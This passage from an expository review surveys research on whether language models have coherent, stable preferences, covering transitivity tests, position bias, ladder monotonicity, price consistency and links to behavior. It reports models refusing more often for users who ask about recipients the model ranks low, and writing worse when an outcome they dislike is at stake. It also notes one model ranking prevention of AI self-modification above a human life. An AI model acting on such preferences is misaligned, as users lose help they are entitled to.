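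This evidence fits indifference, but it also fits a weak preference that a bias toward position A overrides. Averaging would improve the predictions in either case because it removes much of the position effect. A smaller change in the sum would be more informative, as with the bruised apple. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between the car and 3,000 dollars, it should choose 3,100 dollars over the car in both orders. If it kept answering A, it would have either a gap in its preferences or a position bias worth more than 100 dollars. The steps from 1,000 to 3,000 to 10,000 dollars are too large to distinguish these explanations.

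The difference matters when an agent acts on a user's behalf. If the agent is indifferent, the user loses nothing, in the agent's judgment, when it takes the first option. If the agent weakly prefers the second option but takes the first because of its position, a seller can get it to choose a slightly worse product by listing that product first.

### Transitivity tests that allow for noise

As with the music listener, some cycles may be due to chance, even with 20 answers per pair. A model that picks x over y 60 percent of the time has about a 13 percent chance of picking x in fewer than half of 20 answers.

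Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, instead tested two conditions on the underlying probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

$$P_{AB}\ge \tfrac12 \;\text{ and }\; P_{BC}\ge \tfrac12 \;\Longrightarrow\; P_{AC}\ge \tfrac12$$

where P_AB is the probability of choosing A over B. This is the condition we met earlier for an agent with fixed preferences that makes errors less than half the time. The other condition is that every choice follows a transitive ranking drawn at random, as in the test that Yu and colleagues gave their patients. For up to five options, it holds exactly when every three of them satisfy

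$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC} \;\le\; 1$$

This is the earlier limit on majority votes, rewritten with P_CA = 1 − P_AC. Under that limit, the shares for A over B, B over C and C over A can't add up to more than 2.

Choices can satisfy either condition without the other. If A beats B 90 percent of the time, B beats C 90 percent and A beats C 60 percent, weak stochastic transitivity holds, but the sum is 1.2, so no mixture of transitive rankings could have produced these choices. The pooled votes of the three agents in the majority cycle fail weak stochastic transitivity, but their sum is exactly 1, which the mixture condition allows. So for pooled choices, the mixture condition allows for coherent members who disagree, while weak stochastic transitivity tests whether the majority is coherent. Choices that exactly fit the Thurstonian model satisfy both conditions, so the model is stricter than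 either.

Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on gambles from experiments with people. A typical question offered a choice between a 7 in 24 chance of 5 dollars and an 8 in 24 chance of 4.75 dollars. The researchers presented pairs from five sets of five gambles in six formats, in both orders and with ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in total. For each combination of language model, set and format, they calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well each transitivity condition explains the choices with how well an unrestricted statistical model does. They counted a Bayes factor below 0.316 as substantial evidence against the condition and one above 3.16 as substantial evidence for it.

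Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence against transitivity. Ten of these concerned the mixture condition and one weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from models that Meta had trained to chat or follow instructions, and 7 of them came from the instruction-following Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. None came from the base models, which only learn to continue text. Format also mattered, since 6 of the 11 appeared when the question gave probabilities as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize.

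The base models may not be more rational, because a model that always picks the first gamble would do well on the mixture condition. Song and colleagues also pooled the two orders, so such a model would appear to choose each gamble in a pair 50 percent of the time. These shares are well inside the mixture condition, which only about 5 percent of possible patterns satisfy, so the Bayes factor in its favor would be close to 20. The Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity would be exactly 1, because the slightest change to a 50 percent share could tip the majority either way. Both figures assume that all probabilities are equally likely beforehand. In the study, the mixture condition was consistently the better explanation of the base models' choices, as we would expect if those models had weak preferences or followed position, although this doesn't prove that they did.

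### Reading preferences from token probabilities

When the answer is a single letter, researchers can avoid sampling error with an open model by reading the exact probabilities it assigns to A and B. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, published in July 2026, did this for seven open models. For five proprietary models, it mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers. Each question offered investments that differed in expected return and risk, such as one with a return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and another with a return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent.

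Exact probabilities also allow a better correction for position. The last chooser in the table has odds for x of 60 to 1 when x is first and 3 to 20 when it is second. Averaging the two percentages gave 56 percent, but averaging the logarithms of the odds cancels the bias and recovers the original 3 to 1. The study applied this correction before testing transitivity.

It also tested three other properties, including completeness and reflexivity. Completeness is the total probability the model gives to the permitted letters, A and B. A low score means the model tends to say something else, but a high score doesn't rule out gaps in its preferences, since forced choices hide them. Reflexivity concerns questions in which both options are the same investment. The score is 1 if the model gives both letters the same probability and 0 if it always picks the same letter.

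Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the odds between two options stay the same when the researcher adds a third option that is worse than both in return and risk. If a model picks A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, the odds are 4 to 1. If it picks A 60 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 10 percent after the researcher adds C, the odds have fallen to 2 to 1. The score is 2/(1 + r), where r is the factor by which the odds change. In this example r is 2, so the score is 0.67. The table shows the average scores for six of the twelve models.

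| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |

Transitivity was high in every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku, and every model favored an investment with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. Reflexivity was very low in most models, though always picking the same letter loses nothing when the two options are identical.

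The independence scores look more worrying. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, while 0.920 corresponds to a factor of only 1.2. But part of the difference comes from how decisive the models are. Gemma 4 reacts to return and risk almost 40 times as strongly as the small Llama does, so a small shift in how it values the investments produces a large shift in the odds. Across the seven open models, those that react more strongly have lower independence scores, with only one pair of neighbors out of order. When the researchers trained the small Llama to follow the same preferences with two and then four times the strength, its independence score also fell, from 0.948 to 0.857 and then to 0.496.

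A change in the odds is also less serious than a change in which option the model prefers. According to the study, the ranking of investments stays fairly stable while the strength of preference varies, and this variation affects choices only when two options are nearly equal. A utility function that only ranks the options would still hold after such changes. Thurstonian utilities are affected more, because the distances between them depend on the strength of preference.

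To measure when position decides the choice, the study also showed the seven open models each pair of investments in both orders and counted how often they chose the same position twice. This never happened in the 1,260 comparisons where one investment was better in both return and risk. It happened 14 percent of the time when the model had to trade return against risk, and 42 percent of the time when the two investments had about the same estimated utility. This agrees with what Mazeika and colleagues saw in GPT-4o's choice between the car and the money. But the result for trade-offs is a problem for the view that position only expresses indifference, because 14 percent is a high rate of ties for options that the researchers had not matched in value.

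Letting a model reason before it answered strengthened the position bias in all four small open models the researchers tested, by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.2 relative to how strongly each model reacted to return and risk. In one, a Qwen model, the bias also switched from favoring the first option to favoring the second. Training worked better. While teaching the small Llama a chosen attitude to risk, the researchers also penalized it for changing its preference when the options swapped places, and its reflexivity score rose from 0.836 to about 0.99.

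## Whether the fitted utility survives a change of question

A model's utility function should also predict its answers to questions that weren't used to fit the function. If a model prefers a kayak to a horse, it should also prefer a better kayak to the same horse. If it judges that a traveler would pay 140 dollars more for one flight than for another, it should answer consistently when asked about the two fares together. Since 2025, researchers have changed the questions in these and other ways. Models mostly keep the same ranking of options, but the differences in utility between the options often change.

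### Making one option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, turned outcomes from *Utility Engineering* into seven-step ladders, with each original outcome at step 4. Steps 3 to 1 progressively weaken one desirable feature, and steps 5 to 7 strengthen it. In the example from the instructions for writing the ladders, a generator goes from poor quality to excellent. They left out outcomes that differ only in quantity, such as sums of money, and those with no clearly better direction, such as the growth of a religion.

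Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the first drafts. To check that each ladder led upward, the researchers had GPT-5.5 compare the steps in pairs, look for other features that changed along the way, and order all seven steps. They kept 100 of 146 ladders. The check for other features was lenient, because it excluded a ladder only on strong evidence and was inconclusive for 115 of the 146.

Every step of every ladder then faced the same 30 comparison statements. The model chose between the step and the statement 20 times, 10 times in each order. Each ladder and statement therefore produce a curve of seven win rates, and strict monotonicity requires that the curve never fall:

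$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \cdots \le p_7$$

The table gives three imaginary curves, as wins out of 20.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Fails | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 12 | 18 |
| Passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model's score is the share of its 3,000 curves that pass. The next table shows the scores of the six models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning before the answer. It also shows how many curves had a statistically reliable upward trend, which is a less strict measure.

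| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

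Strict monotonicity is a demanding test because a curve can fail at any of six steps, and losing a single trial can be enough. If a model's win rate had an independent one in 12 chance of falling at each step, 59 percent of its curves would pass. That is close to the study's average of 59.5 percent across all 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

Less strict measures give better results. One measure is how much of the variation in the observed curve is explained by the closest steadily rising or falling curve. This was 99.7 percent for the failing curve in the table and 93.2 percent on average across the study. On average, 77.2 percent of curves had a reliable upward trend. When the models chose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time.

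The researchers also fitted a formula to four fifths of the pairings of steps and statements and used it to predict the rest. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder's outcome and one in which it didn't, the formula assigned the higher probability to the first 91.8 percent of the time. With the steps shuffled, this fell to 66.4 percent. So the models do respond to the steps, but not reliably enough to prevent some curves from falling.

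Strict monotonicity is too lenient on flat curves. The third curve in the first table passes because it never falls, even though the model's choices don't respond to the ladder at all. This happens when the comparison statement is so good or so bad that no step on the ladder could change the choice, much as a shopper whose budget lines rarely cross has few chances to be inconsistent. Opus 4.6 scored best on strict monotonicity but had the fewest curves with a reliable upward trend, and its average curves were nearly flat.

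The same problem complicates the result on reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more coherent, and strict monotonicity improved in five of the six models. But the share of curves with an upward trend fell in all six. Some of the improvement may therefore come from firmer choices, which produce flatter curves, rather than from a better ordering. The prediction test supports this for GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini. Reasoning made their choices easier to predict, but most or all of that gain also appeared when the researchers shuffled the steps.

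Larger models didn't reliably score higher. Mini beat the larger standard model with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters scored 60.0 percent. *Utility Engineering* found that coherence increases with capability, but that result may depend on how researchers measure coherence. The differences between topics are harder to interpret. With reasoning, the average score was 89 percent for life and species but 39 percent for personal freedom. This gap might reflect disagreement about freedom in the training text, but the categories contained only four and three ladders, respectively.

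Models seem to handle quantities better than qualities. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted utilities to outcomes that differed in how many people or animals were saved. Within each group, such as one country or species, the utilities rose almost perfectly with the number saved (average rank correlation 0.9998). But a fitted utility combines many comparisons, so it can rise smoothly even if some of the individual curves fall.

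### Putting a price on the difference

An agent that shops for someone often needs to know how many dollars more one option is worth to that person than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether models give consistent amounts. They gave six models a short description of a user, such as "Keeping the fare low is my main priority", and asked two kinds of question. In an item question, the model estimates the most the user would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In an offer question, the model is given two items with their prices and estimates how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

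If the user values item x at U(x) dollars, the offer a of item x at price p is worth

$$U(a) = U(x) - p$$

An item question asks for U(x). For a second offer b, of item y at price q, the offer question asks for

$$U(b) - U(a) = [U(y) - q] - [U(x) - p]$$

The item values can be any numbers. The only assumption is that paying a dollar always costs the user one dollar of value.

Suppose flight x costs 200 dollars and flight y costs 300. According to the model's answers, the user would pay at most 260 dollars for x and 400 for y. The user would gain 60 dollars from buying x and 100 from buying y, so the fare for y could rise by 40 dollars before the user became indifferent. If the model's answer to the offer question is 15 dollars, it differs from this figure by 25 dollars, or 10 percent of the average fare, but y is still the better buy under both answers. An answer of −15 dollars would mean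 that y had to become cheaper before the user was indifferent, which would reverse the preference.

Another test compares x and y through a third offer. Suppose that, by the model's answers, the third offer is worth 10 dollars more than x at its listed fare, and y at its listed fare is worth 20 dollars more than the third offer. Then y should be worth 30 dollars more than x, not 15.

Ford and colleagues also tested all the answers jointly. They found the item values that best fit the answers and measured the remaining error. For the two item answers and the offer answer in our example, the best values are about 268 dollars for x and 392 dollars for y. Each answer is then off by about 8 dollars, or 3.3 percent of the average fare. The remaining error can therefore be only 3.3 percent when two ways of asking disagree by 10 percent.

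Each model took nine joint tests, one for each combination of three user descriptions and three markets, and gave 15 answers to every question. No model passed all nine tests. Five models failed every one, and Qwen 3.6 failed four. The table shows the average remaining error as a percentage of price. The last two columns compare answers to offer questions with answers to item questions. The first of these shows how often the answers differed by more than chance would explain, and the second shows how often they clearly favored opposite offers, both as a share of comparisons.

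| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Answers differ | Preference reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
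| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Qwen's answers differed least often, but its errors were not small. Its answers probably varied more from call to call, which makes a real disagreement harder to distinguish from chance. The hotel errors are also hard to compare with the others because each hotel test had 23 questions about three rooms, while each flight test had 38 questions about 19 flights. The fitted values could therefore adjust more to fit disagreements about flights.

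Going through an intermediate offer produced smaller disagreements, with reversals in at most 4.2 percent of cases. Splitting a comparison into many small stages increased the errors. For GPT-OSS, the average gap between the direct answer and the sum of the stages rose from 8.3 percent of the price with two stages to 36.2 percent with 16, though this test covered only four comparisons.

The vague user descriptions don't explain these failures by themselves. Suppose the model answers for a different imaginary traveler each time, and every traveler is coherent and values offers at U(x) − p. The average answers should still agree, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Unlike majority voting, averaging these dollar values can't make a coherent group incoherent. The averages would disagree only if the kind of question affected which travelers the model answered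 for or what it said they would pay.

But some coherent people would fail the test. A traveler with a tight budget may care much more about a dollar when the fare is high, whereas every dollar counts the same in U(x) − p. The results therefore count against a single set of dollar values, but not against every utility function.

Some newer models pass tests that check only whether answers move in the right direction. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, had six models advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers and lakes in return for an annual tax. The share of yes votes should fall as the tax rises. The highest acceptable tax should not fall if the program covers more water, and it should rise with the household's income. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every comparison that could be scored. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed some. In five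 of eight comparisons, they valued improving a whole region less than improving the local area inside it.

Even so, one model gave very different answers to two forms of the same question. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote in all 600 first-round trials, including those with a tax of 3,000 dollars a year on an income of 75,000. When the researchers asked for the highest acceptable tax, its median answers were between 575 and 1,650 dollars, even though the household in that question had a higher income of 100,000. The voting prompt always listed "No" before "Yes", so position bias may partly explain the difference. Alexander and Kling didn't ask the two newest models for a highest acceptable tax, so we don't know whether those models would answer the two forms consistently.

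### The same order with different distances

These failures are compatible with the low cycle rates in the forced-choice studies. A cycle depends only on which option wins each comparison, so the absence of cycles shows that preferences are ordinally coherent. Cardinal coherence also requires the differences in value between options to be consistent. Suppose a model's answers imply that B is worth $10 more than A, C is worth $10 more than B, and C is worth $50 more than A. The order is transitive, but no set of values fits all three answers, because the first two imply that C is worth only $20 more than A.

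A ladder can also fail without a cycle. In the failing curve above, step 5 beats the comparison statement in 13 trials and step 6 beats it in 12, both more than half. If the model also prefers step 6 to step 5, the majority order is transitive, with step 6 first, step 5 second and the statement last.

A fall like this would still be a problem if it reflected the model's true probabilities. Suppose the model always picks step 6 over step 5, but picks step 5 over the statement 65 percent of the time and step 6 over the statement only 60 percent of the time. The sum in the condition for mixtures of transitive rankings is then 1 + 0.65 − 0.60 = 1.05, which exceeds the limit of 1. Any ranking that puts step 5 above the statement must also put step 6 above it, so step 6 should win at least as often. For the same reason, a group of coherent members who all prefer step 6 to step 5 could not produce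 these choices. A difference of one win in 20 could easily be chance in a model whose answers vary, but Ajayi and colleagues used the setting that varies answers least, and most win rates were close to 0 or 100 percent.

The task a model is working on can also change the distances. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no other task, and fitted separate Thurstonian utilities for each context. The overall rankings were very similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but an average of 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

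The exchange rates between outcomes changed more. An exchange rate is the ratio of two utilities, with "no change" set at zero. Trhlik and colleagues found that for the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For example, if saving a life has a utility of 2 and receiving a million dollars has a utility of 1, the life is worth two such payments. If the utilities are 1.5 and 0.3 in another context, the life is worth five. Saving the life ranks higher in both contexts, but the exchange rate is 2.5 times as high in the second. Firmer choices alone wouldn't explain this change, since multiplying all the utilities by the same factor leaves their ratios unchanged.

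Some changes in rank involved human deaths. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

Hotel bookings show a similar pattern. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) fitted utilities to models' choices between New York hotels and calculated how much each model would pay per night for one more point on a ten-point review scale. None of four changes to the prompt made a model clearly stop favoring good reviews and low prices. But the amount for Phi-4 Mini fell from $1,020 to $147 when it reasoned before answering, and the amount for Gemma 2 9B rose from $70 to $215 when the prompt described a client.

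Utilities fitted to choices between two hotels still helped to predict choices among five. The predictions were correct in 42 to 52 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent by chance. An analyst could use these utilities to guess which hotel a model will book, but not to tell a user the value a model places on a better review score.

### Letting the model decline to choose

Forced choices can also create a ranking when the model would otherwise express no preference. *Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries in pairs, using two rating scales. The four-point scale made GPT-4o favor one country in each pair, and its answers again produced a ranking. The five-point scale added "No preference" in the middle, and GPT-4o chose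 that option for every pair, so all the countries got the same score.

This undermines the claim that GPT-4o has a firm ranking of lives by nationality, but it doesn't show which scale is right. GPT-4o may be indifferent, with some small irrelevant influence affecting its forced choices. It may have learned to avoid ranking nationalities whenever the question allows it. Or it may have a gap in its preferences, since "No preference" could mean either a gap or indifference. Adding one life to one side would help distinguish indifference from the other two explanations, as bruising the apple did.

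Khan and colleagues found that less obvious changes matter too. They asked five models 180 survey questions and reversed the order of the possible answers, or had the models reply with the text of an answer instead of its number. Each change significantly affected every model's answers, though neither should matter. In another experiment, models rated pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Having the model explain itself first significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. So did having it rate each letter separately instead of comparing the two.

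### Comparisons with people

People also contradict themselves when questions change, so a model's failures are hard to judge without human results on the same test. Chen and colleagues gave people the budget tests, but Ajayi and colleagues tested only models, as did Ford and colleagues. We don't know how many of a person's ladder curves would fall, or how far a person's item and offer answers would disagree. Ford and colleagues note that wording is known to affect how much people say they would pay, and recommend running their test on people.

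Existing comparisons with humans mostly measure how much models value things, not how coherent their preferences are. Real households had already taken the water quality survey. At an income of 75,000 dollars, Claude Sonnet 5's amounts averaged about four times those of the households, and GPT-5.6 Terra's about six times, even though both models passed the tests of direction. For hotels, Kireyev collected published estimates of what one more review point is worth to people. The highest was about 61 dollars a night, while the models' values ranged from 68 to 1,071 dollars. However, the human studies used different methods, and nobody has given people the same hotel choices.

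*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) used shopping experiments to compare how strongly product ratings and presentation affect the choices of 17 models and of people. Even GPT-4o Mini, which responded relatively weakly to ratings, was about 20 percentage points more likely to choose a product with a higher rating, more than four times the effect in people. A strong response to ratings can still be coherent, since an agent may care a great deal about quality.

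Khan and colleagues come closest to comparing models' sensitivity to format with a human baseline. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers of people in different countries had a standard deviation of 0.114, and changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than that. But the human figure measures differences between countries under a single format, so it doesn't show how much the same people would have changed their answers if the options had appeared in reverse order.

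## Whether measured preferences guide what models do

A utility function might stay the same however the questions are worded and still predict only a model's answers to questions about preferences. It can predict how an AI agent will advise, work or bargain only if the same utilities also show up when nobody asks about preferences. So far, they show up clearly in the advice models give but hardly at all in the quality of their work.

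### Free-form answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues took a first step beyond forced choices by asking models open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire if they could save only one. They also fitted utilities to the possible answers and counted how often a model named the one with the highest utility. This share rose with models' exam scores (a correlation of 0.87) and passed 60 percent for the largest models. Chance would produce a much lower figure for a question with many possible answers.

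The utilities therefore don't depend on the model having to reply with A or B. But some readers objected that the test still measures stated preference, since naming a painting to save doesn't actually save it. A language model can only produce text, but some of that text is work, such as an essay or a computer program, and its quality can vary even when no one asks the model about its preferences.

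### Working for a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, published in June 2026, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, write better when an outcome they prefer is at stake. Each outcome was either a political policy or a number of lives saved, among people of a given religion or nationality or animals of a given species. They fitted separate Thurstonian utilities for each model and type of outcome. These utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9 percent for every model and type of outcome.

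Each model then entered imaginary competitions to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. According to the prompt, a sponsor would respond to a winning entry by funding a particular outcome, such as a conservation program estimated to save 60 giant pandas. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two entries in both orders without knowing which outcome each entry was for, and the majority decided the winner.

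More than half of the 8,400 pairs ended in a tie. In the rest, the high-utility entry won 51.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval from 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome.

By itself, this result could mean that the models can't vary the quality of their writing, that the judges can't detect the difference, or that the models ignore the sentence about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three other comparisons.

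| First entry | Second entry | First entry wins |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Request for maximum effort | No such request | 76.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class" | Model told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

Asking the models for effort reliably improved their writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, even though the sponsor's outcome was the same for both entries (a healthcare program at a children's hospital). This rules out the first two explanations. The results for harmful outcomes, such as research into bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups, count against the third. The models wrote worse entries for these outcomes even after the researchers removed outright refusals, so they evidently don't ignore what the sponsor will fund in this kind of competition prompt.

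The preferred outcome didn't reliably win more often when the gap in utility was wider, either. In the tenth of pairs with the widest gap, it won 57.3 percent of the time, but *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, attributes this entirely to the policies. The models seem to have written worse entries for policies they ranked very low, much as they did for the harmful outcomes. Entries for policies they ranked high did no better than entries with no outcome attached.

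### What the null result leaves open

A coherent agent doesn't always work harder for a better reward. Suppose it chooses its effort e to maximize

$$P(e)\,u - c(e)$$

where P(e) is its chance of winning, u is how much better the outcome is than losing, and c(e) is the cost of the effort. If effort costs nothing, the agent should do its best for every outcome it prefers to nothing. Many of the low-utility outcomes still saved a life, so equally good entries for both outcomes are what we would expect from such an agent.

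The effort control weakens this explanation, because an agent already doing its best couldn't improve when asked. Entries written after the effort request beat ordinary entries, but high-utility entries did no better than the same kind of ordinary entry, winning 48.6 percent of the time. However, the request may have changed what the models treated as good writing. Essays written after it were 17 words longer on average and used more rare words, and the judges tended to prefer longer entries. A model might have tried equally hard both times but written a more elaborate essay when the prompt stressed that the essay was important.

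On standard tests, it is more plausible that models always do their best. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that a strongly worded request for effort didn't raise scores on tests of science, mathematics and coding, which is why the researchers turned to writing. In a further check on coding problems, the models solved 57.7 percent with a high-utility outcome at stake and 59.5 percent with a low-utility one. This result is weak evidence about their preferences, since asking for more effort made no difference either.

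The models may also have realized that the sponsor was imaginary. The post replies that the harmful outcomes were just as imaginary and still had an effect, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. The first point is weaker, because a model that has learned to avoid helping with bioweapons might do so even in an obvious fiction.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured this way don't act as incentives. The evidence on writing quality supports this conclusion, although the interval is also consistent with a small effect. But preferences can influence behavior in other ways. For example, a model may write equally well for every cause and still recommend the ones it prefers.

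### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether preferences predict behavior in five leading models, which they don't name (*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, 2026). They showed the models pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients and asked which they preferred. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The rankings from the two questions were almost identical, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

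Giving this kind of advice closely resembles answering the preference question, since the model again picks one of two names. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to follow their own preferences. Refusals are better evidence, because nobody asked the models to show a preference by refusing. All five models refused more often when a question involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. A user who asks about a charity the model ranks low may therefore get less help without knowing why.

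Preferences had mixed effects on accuracy. Slama and colleagues asked the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when a recipient they preferred would benefit, one was less accurate, and two showed no reliable difference. The effects were tiny, with one model's accuracy rising from 88.9 percent for its least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for its most preferred. The researchers found no significant effect on longer tasks that required web searches or hacking, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

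The researchers suggest two explanations. Training to be helpful may override a model's preferences whenever it is doing a task for a user, in which case the preferences might reappear in models with less of this training. Or the rankings may reflect associations learned from text, which influence the names a model recommends but not how well it works. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because the researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum.

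### Preferences in strategic games

Giving advice costs a model nothing, whereas a player in a game often has to give up some of its own winnings to help the other side. In October 2026, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared the preferences that three open models showed in such games with those they showed in 15 simpler choice tests, most of them established in research on people. They fitted the same utility function to both (apart from a constant scale):

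$$U = m\,[(1-a)X + aY] \;-\; q\,|X-Y| \;+\; g\,E$$

Here X is the model's own money, Y is the other player's money and E is an environmental outcome. The model places weights m, q and g on money, inequality and the environment. Altruism, a, is the share of m placed on the other player's money.

In one of the three games, players decide how many of their tokens to contribute to a shared project. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.4 to the contributor, for a net loss of 0.6, and gives the other player 0.8. An agent that cares only about money should then contribute if its altruism exceeds 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43.

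A player that keeps its tokens isn't necessarily selfish. It may have overlooked that the other player copies its moves, or it may have made a mistake. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate preferences and imperfect decision-making together. In their model, the probability of choosing one of the 11 possible moves is

$$P = (1-\epsilon)\,\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}} + \omega\,p_{\text{one}}\big] + \frac{\epsilon}{11}$$

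where p_full is the probability of the move if the player considers all the remaining rounds, p_one is the probability if it considers only the current round, ω is how often it does the latter, and ε is how often it picks a move at random. If p_full is 60 percent, p_one is 10 percent, ω is 0.2 and ε is 0.11, the predicted probability is 45.5 percent. Other parameters allow for discounting the future, repeating the last move and choosing less than perfectly among good moves.

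All three models valued the other player's money about as much as their own in the choice tests, but their altruism was close to zero in the games. They also cared less about the environment in the games. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because in the last round of every game, when there was nothing left to plan, the models still took more for themselves than the choice tests predicted.

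The gap in altruism is easier to interpret than the environmental one, because some of the choice tests involved real causes, such as retiring carbon permits, whereas the games used abstract environmental units. A model could reasonably care about real causes but not about abstract units.

The models' choices in different games were more consistent with one another. Abels and colleagues also gave the models personas with different priorities, fitted the parameters in one game and used them to predict choices in another. In most cases, these predictions were at least as accurate as predictions that assumed the model followed its persona perfectly. Much of this success may come from the personas, which made the same model behave very differently. Even so, the same instructions could produce different weights in different games. Models told to care only about the environment gave it an average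 weight of 0.98 in a game about avoiding a shared loss, but 0.42 in a game about managing a shared resource.

A model may have one utility function that roughly describes its choices in tests and another that describes its moves in games. An analyst who pooled the two kinds of choices could find them incoherent even if each kind was coherent on its own. The researchers warn that their method can't always separate preferences from errors. All their games were also short, and the model played against a scripted partner whose rule it knew.

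### Do decisions match stated probabilities?

When outcomes are uncertain, a decision depends on probabilities as well as utilities. A doctor may order a test because the patient is probably ill, or because missing an illness would be terrible. We can tell these reasons apart only if the doctor's stated probabilities are the ones the decision was based on. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, gives conditions under which the probabilities a language model reports can't be the true beliefs of any rational agent.

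In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed two tests of this kind that work for any utility function. The first checks whether the reported probability reflects all the information the model has about the outcome. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30 percent chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only some of them. If those patients turn out to have the disease more often than the others, the model's decisions contain information that its probabilities leave out. The second test checks whether the model more often chooses actions that suit an ill patient as its reported probability of illness rises.

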